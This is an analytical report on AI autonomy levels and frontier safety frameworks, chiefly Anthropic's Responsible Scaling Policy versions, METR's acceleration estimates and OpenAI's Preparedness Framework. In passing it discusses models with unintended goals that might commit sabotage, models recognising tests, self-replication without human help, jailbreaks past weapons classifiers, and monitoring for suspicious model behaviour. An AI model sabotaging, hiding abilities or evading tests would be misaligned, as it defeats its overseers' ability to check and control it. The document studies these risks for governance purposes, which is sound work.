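
The setting would also matter for an autonomy certificate, because a certificate states a maximum level of autonomy. A developer seeking a Level 4 certificate would presumably have to prevent users from switching off the approvals, or show that the agent still stops before consequential actions when the approvals are off.

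Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five autonomy levels to help courts divide liability for harm caused by AI agents. Developers would bear more of the liability as users lose control. Interface admits that the levels are hard to apply, and its paper is inconsistent about Level 3. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at Level 3, but in a later passage users remain responsible up to and including that level.

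The programmer gave up some control by switching off the requests. If a court simply followed the rule that less control means less liability, this would shift liability to the developer. Interface warns against this because people might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It wants users to remain responsible for choosing and overseeing agents. To apply that standard, a court would need to know which setting was in force when the faulty fix went live, and whether the sub-agents already at work had switched to it. Interface recommends that agents keep logs of their decisions and of each handover of control.

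## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2026

Unlike most scales for general AI and for agents, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) imposed obligations. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It modelled the levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs.

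### How the first levels worked

If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to use stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's controls. ASL-2 was the basic set of safeguards for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous models.

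Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards would suit models several generations away. It committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It also expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by hostile states, would be beyond what one company could manage alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

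Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the steps the company would take if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. Anthropic would look for temporary measures that were just as safe, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network.
2. If it found none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.
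3. It would pause the training of any model that was equally or more capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

Anthropic thought that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights.

### Nine versions in under three years

The log of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with levels for both models and safeguards |
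| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from safeguard standards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and added a second weapons threshold |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the future levels and the promise to pause, and added Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
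| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, request external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the research threshold again and changed who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

From version 2.0 onward, "ASL" meant only a set of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. Anthropic could therefore require different safeguards for different dangers. Under version 2.2, a model that could do a junior researcher's job but was no help with weapons would have needed ASL-3 security against theft, but not the ASL-3 filters on its answers. Under the first version, it would probably have counted as an "ASL-3 model" and needed both.

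Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, whereas the first version had relied on tests chosen in advance. If Anthropic couldn't make that argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic relaxed one trigger at the same time. In the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, as first defined, did not call for ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

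With the new version, Anthropic admitted four lapses in the policy's first year:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, arguably without the policy update this required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
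- The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for.

The buffer was meant to ensure that tests flagged a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) away from being dangerous. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test where 70% would be alarming. To establish the buffer, testers need to know that a model with six times the effective compute would still score below 70%. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this with confidence.

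Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and a delay of three days does seem trivial. But it dealt with several of them by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, so the policy's exact numbers lasted only a year. It had a good reason for the longer interval, since its teams had been rushing through frequent tests instead of improving them.

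### When the thresholds stopped forming levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) divided the threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy also added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 covered helping people with basic technical training, and the new CBRN-4 covered substantially helping the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources.

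The number in a capability threshold's name no longer always matched the level of safeguards it required. CBRN-3 required ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security, but AI R&D-4 also required only ASL-3 security, plus a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals of their own.

Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached it. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to replacing a researcher and still be of little use to a weapons programme, so no single level describes it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had avoided this problem by grading agents separately on each dimension.

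### ASL-3 comes into force

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The level's main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers and block those that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The security standard protects the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, among others, but does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

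Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard in version 2.2. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now it also excluded any insider who had continuing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a request worded to get past the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

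This argument has a gap, because a single insider who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic eased the standard just before having to meet it. The name stayed the same, so "ASL-3 security" alone doesn't tell a reader whether a model is protected against the employees with the most access.

By Anthropic's own assessment, ASL-3 still achieved much of what the company wanted from it. Anthropic says the standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it could put the safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Other companies' behaviour supports part of this assessment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing one.

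### Why biology stayed ambiguous

Anthropic assesses CBRN-3 by comparing what attackers could achieve with a model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist knowledge. It concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests mostly measure what a model knows, and a novice with the right instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore also supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

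Evidence of safety from a slow trial soon goes out of date. Suppose a trial begins in spring and finds in autumn that the model gave novices little help. By then the company has a stronger model, and the trial doesn't show that this one is safe. If the trial had found that the model helped a lot, the result would probably apply to the stronger model too.

Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". The company still acted, applying the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It is hard to convince a competitor to pay for expensive safeguards when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold.

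### Ruling out AI R&D-4

Anthropic could quickly rule out AI R&D-4 for a model that could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, because such a model could not replace a researcher. But the test can't determine whether a model that passes has reached the level. That model might be able to do a junior researcher's whole job, or it might be good at self-contained tasks and poor at everything else.

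Anthropic wrote when releasing both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

Besides making that judgement, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. At the launch of Opus 4.5, it had promised to do this for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report was probably close to the written argument that Anthropic would have had to produce if the model had crossed AI R&D-4. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, because the work got done whether or not the model had crossed it. But it also meant that the threshold had little effect on what Anthropic did. Two weeks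 later, Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 in its new policy.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer commits the company to pausing whenever it can't keep risks acceptable. It also drops safeguard levels for future models, because Anthropic had found lists of required controls "overly rigid". ASL-4 was therefore never fully defined. In Version 2.2, Anthropic had promised more information about the level "in a future update", but it removed the level in the next one. Security against theft by states, which ASL-4 would have required, became a recommendation to the whole industry. GovAI notes that the policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations without explanation.

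Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and still calls them "ASL-3". It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. The CBRN-3 threshold has nearly the same wording but is limited to chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, so earlier assessments of it are still useful. AI R&D-4, however, has no direct successor.

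For each threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. It also adds a risk category for AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit sabotage with catastrophic results.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it has a clear lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with models that capable can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. These are the cases in which a delay would least weaken Anthropic's position against its rivals.

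### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The zone of ambiguity weakened its public case that the risks were serious. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the help it had hoped for was not coming soon. The requirements at the higher levels were also very hard for one company to meet. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

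Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

That argument depends on how far behind a pause would leave the company and how much its safety research helps others. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would lose money by pausing. But it has some merit, because a pause by one developer would not make other developers' models safer.

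### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. According to GovAI, they complained that Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was. The opening of version 2.2 calls the policy a public commitment and mentions no exceptions. But a footnote on page 13 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

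The footnote is a better defence of the later versions than of the first. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 to cover a competitor that merely lacked equivalent safeguards. So people who read the original promise as nearly unconditional were right.

GovAI's researchers at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options once the safeguards became too demanding. It could pause and fall behind, though they had already thought a pause unlikely. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures, which they preferred.

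They still objected that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work, and that other companies might weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain capability.

The case for dropping the promise is strongest if Anthropic would never have kept it. Nobody can know whether it would have, because the situation the promise covered had not arisen when Anthropic changed the policy. A promise to pause is also most useful when pausing is expensive, so the expected expense is a weak reason to withdraw it. GovAI argues more convincingly that openly changing a promise is better than quietly evading it.

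### Failed levels or a failed commitment

Only the first of Anthropic's three reasons concerns the levels themselves. Even if a perfect test had shown exactly when a model crossed the next threshold, the commitment would have been in trouble, because the company would still have faced competitors without the same duty, a government with other priorities and a security standard that it could not meet.

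In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its model had crossed the threshold. It adopted the safeguards anyway because they were practical to implement, so it did not need to settle the model's level first.

The two problems make each other worse. Another of Anthropic's justifications, GovAI reports, was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Withholding that declaration is easier to defend when the evidence is ambiguous. Leaving ASL-4 undefined in 2023 was honest about what nobody knew then, but it also let Anthropic commit to safeguards without knowing what they would cost.

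### Risk Reports in place of levels

Under the new policy, Anthropic describes the danger from its models mainly in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. One chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether models with goals their developers didn't intend could do catastrophic harm. It breaks the argument into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

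A reader who rejects one claim in a risk report can see how much of the conclusion depends on it, but a label like "ASL-3" does not show this. However, a level comes with a list of required safeguards, while how strictly an argument is assessed depends on who judges it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether each report is adequate.

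The policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that matters to the conclusions. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the research threshold, a disagreement that the new format made public but didn't settle.

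The roadmap has also led to some measurable work. One goal was for Anthropic to get past the biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, as GovAI had expected.

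### Since version 3.0

Anthropic has continued to rewrite its thresholds. In version 3.0, the higher weapons threshold covered help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic now asks whether a well-funded team could use a model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. It also lowered the minimum harm covered to a level comparable to COVID-19. The new wording is more specific about what the model must be able to do, but testers still have to judge whether it can replace such a specialist.

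Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had by then declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause it had once promised also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejects stopping or pausing AI development but wants to slow it down. He calls the company's recent measures voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

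## A threshold nobody could read: whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends mainly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, though it is also met if the company's models could replace its researchers altogether. The threshold has been hard to judge, even though a doubling looks easier to check than the old AI R&D-4 threshold, which Anthropic had found too subjective. In less than nine months, Anthropic reworded the new threshold twice, and an outside evaluator with unusual access could say only that the company had plausibly crossed it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, one day after writing that its newest model did not meet it.

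### What has to double

Under version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, an Anthropic model reached the threshold when the company judged it able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The threshold covered research in any field where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because models are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess.

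Readers noticed that the sentence could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning. In its example, a company normally triples its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the company has doubled its pace if it achieves the equivalent of 81-fold, rather than 18-fold, in one year.

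Anthropic said this update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two meanings can give different answers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. If he is right, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold by the summer under the productivity reading. Models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, though, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to program may still wait weeks for a training run.

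Version 3.1 also introduced the two routes that version 3.4 still uses. On the first, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. On the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic has changed the test for the second route each time:

| Version | What doubles | Compared with | What the trend must promise |
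|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | AI progress, or possibly productivity | 2018–2024 | Nothing further |
| 3.1, April | The rate of progress in capabilities | The rate expected without significant help from AI | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration |
| 3.4, July | The same | That rate, and also the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help | It "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration |

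The July change dealt with a hypothetical case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI kept it at 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1, but it is no faster than before, so it fails the one in version 3.4. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

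The second route also changed what the threshold applies to. In version 3.0, it applied to what "a model" could do. Since April, Anthropic has also been able to meet it through its overall rate of progress, even if no single model does.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

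The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic turned to the pace of progress, and wrote in the public report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had been a key reason the faster trend continued.

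The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a factor just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version of the report and published its review on 5 November. It calculated from the report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", which seems right, since "less than two" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

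The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter much. On the capability index that Anthropic uses, the older pace was roughly 15 points a year, so the difference would be less than half a point a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on the same index between what appear to be two versions of a single model.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own measurements. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used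 mostly to analyse the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, whose results testers can grade, and it may not carry over to open-ended work. The figures were:

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
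| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the effect of choosing which models to include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when METR added recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. An outsider who saw only public releases would have had weaker evidence of acceleration.

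The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from a more basic problem, which is that "twice as fast" makes sense only if a one-point gain near the top of the index represents as much progress as one near the bottom. In Stevens's terms, the question is whether the index is more than an ordinal scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it in effect stretched some parts of the scale and compressed others, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The data alone therefore can't determine whether the ratio is above 2.

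According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of index may matter too. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index differs from the public one it is based on because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while high scores on the public one depend more on mathematics. The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming an index or stating whose models count.

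### How the baseline moves the answer

Whether a company's pace has doubled can depend on the comparison period. Suppose its index rises by 7 points in year 1, 9 in year 2, 11 in year 3 and 18 in year 4. The rise in year 4 is twice the average of the previous three years, but only about 1.6 times the rise in year 3.

| Baseline | Average rise per year | Year 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 8 | 2.25 |
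| Years 1 to 3 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Year 3 only | 11 | 1.64 |

Version 3.4 narrows the choice of baseline by requiring the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose the company makes two generations a year, and that without AI it would have managed no more than 8 points in year 4. If AI gave no significant help before year 4, the baseline is years 2 and 3, and the company is below the threshold at 1.8. If AI was already a significant help in year 3, only years 1 and 2 are eligible, and the company is above the threshold at 2.25. The scores are the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide when AI's help became significant, and engineers who have used coding assistants for years might well disagree about the date.

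Anthropic's real baseline has a similar weakness. METR acknowledged that the company had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares this with OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit a year later. In that case its new pace would be fast, but there would be less reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

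dprkay tried another interpretation and redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The pace after the jump was then 1.63 times the pace before it. METR's evidence from newer unreleased models counts against a jump with no lasting change, but a jump and a moderate acceleration together also fit the data quite well.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

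The second route also requires that automated research, rather than more staff or computing, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this guess was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

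Part of the improvement may have come from human research. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but said this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive.

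The interviews and polls from the autumn are hard to convert into a rate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and nothing in its data suggests that Anthropic's models were improving anywhere near 12 times faster.

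Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave a reader who doubts the estimate of 80% with little to go on except METR's reputation. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic officer responsible for the policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

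### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
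- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what it had seen in current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes the model's tests and risks. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

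The two documents are compatible because the card assesses one model, while the filing relies on the second route, which lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects but has not observed. There is a good argument for counting expectations, because a trend appears in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for the scores will adopt its safeguards late.

But forecasts are even harder to check than past scores. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR says it could not share forecasts for future models. The announcement also did not settle the argument about July. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, concluded from its assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

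### What Anthropic has to do now

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models;
- test its models systematically for harmful goals;
- make its own attempts to break its safeguards more effective than those of its bug bounty participants;
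- publish Risk Reports on all this, with at least one independent outside review.

Much of this was already under way, and Anthropic had met the bug bounty goal in October. The policy's stricter recommendations, such as safeguards that even the chief executive could not bypass, are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has, a strict reader could argue that no review is required yet. This may make little practical difference, since METR has already reviewed parts of the August report. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic reads the rule.

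In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It paused releases at the end of that month, but Amodei presents the company's recent measures as voluntary, so the pause is not evidence that the threshold forced a delay.

### What clearer wording could settle

Anthropic could have avoided some of the confusion by naming the index, fixing the baseline dates and stating whether other developers' models count. It could also have set a time limit on "expect", since a doubling expected next month calls for a different response from one expected in three years. METR and Anthropic could then at least have calculated the same ratio.

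They would still have disagreed about what it meant. No definition can establish how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because nobody can observe the company both with and without it over the same period. A definition also can't make a point on the index represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. A very exact rule might even have made things worse, because Anthropic could have treated 1.97 as safely below the threshold when the plausible range ran from well under 2 to nearly 3.

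A rule for handling an uncertain answer would have helped more. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could argue otherwise. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 and an admission that the true figure might exceed 2 would probably have triggered the duties in August. As a gentler alternative, the current policy suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter duties. Anthropic has not yet added any for automated research.

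## OpenAI's risk levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the top level of its safety framework for the first time and released it two days later. The framework's first version would have allowed the release only if safeguards had lowered the model's score by two levels. Since that version, OpenAI had changed both what the levels measured and its rules for handling dangerous models.

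### Four levels, scored twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's first policy, and is separate from the five stages OpenAI uses to describe progress towards AGI. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each had its own ladder of four levels. In paraphrase, the ladder for cybersecurity was:

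| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Help attackers only with tasks other than programming, such as translation |
| Medium | Make skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks |
| High | Find valuable ways into well-protected systems by itself, or carry out such an attack from a detailed strategy |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in any software by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

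OpenAI presented these as levels of risk, although the definitions describe what a model can do. Risk also depends on the safeguards around a model, so OpenAI planned to score each model twice. Testers would first score the model without safeguards, after tuning it to be as dangerous as they could make it. This score would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. Testers would then run the same evaluations with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could release the model only if this second score was medium or below in every category, and could continue developing it only if the score was high or below.

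The second score could measure safeguards inside the model. If OpenAI trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas, and it refuses every time testers ask, the score falls. But a company can also watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who make them. Testers who question a model for an afternoon can't tell whether the company would ban someone in time.

### The 2025 rewrite

OpenAI dropped the second score in April 2025, and in its change log it called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed". The levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measure only capability, and OpenAI uses a separate report to assess how well the safeguards work.

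Only two levels remain, High and Critical. A model is High in a category if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

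OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in operations. Moving from low to medium had indeed triggered nothing. The line between medium and high had determined what OpenAI could release, and OpenAI kept it as the High threshold. But the public lost an early warning, because a model can now improve a great deal below High without any change in its rating.

The two remaining names have also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, the bar for High seems to have fallen, because automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets is now enough. In biology, the bar rose in one respect. In 2023, a model was rated High if it helped an expert create any new biological threat. Under the 2025 version, helping an expert create a new threat counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical. As a result, nobody can convert an old rating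 into a new one without going back to the evidence.

One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might act against their developers' wishes inside the company. But it objected that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, so two careful people could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is "sufficiently" small. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the risk is low enough, advised by an internal safety group that it can overrule or bypass, though the board can reverse the decision.

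### Persuasion and competitors

OpenAI also stopped grading persuasion after models including GPT-4o and o1 had reached medium. It now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and was better handled by other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

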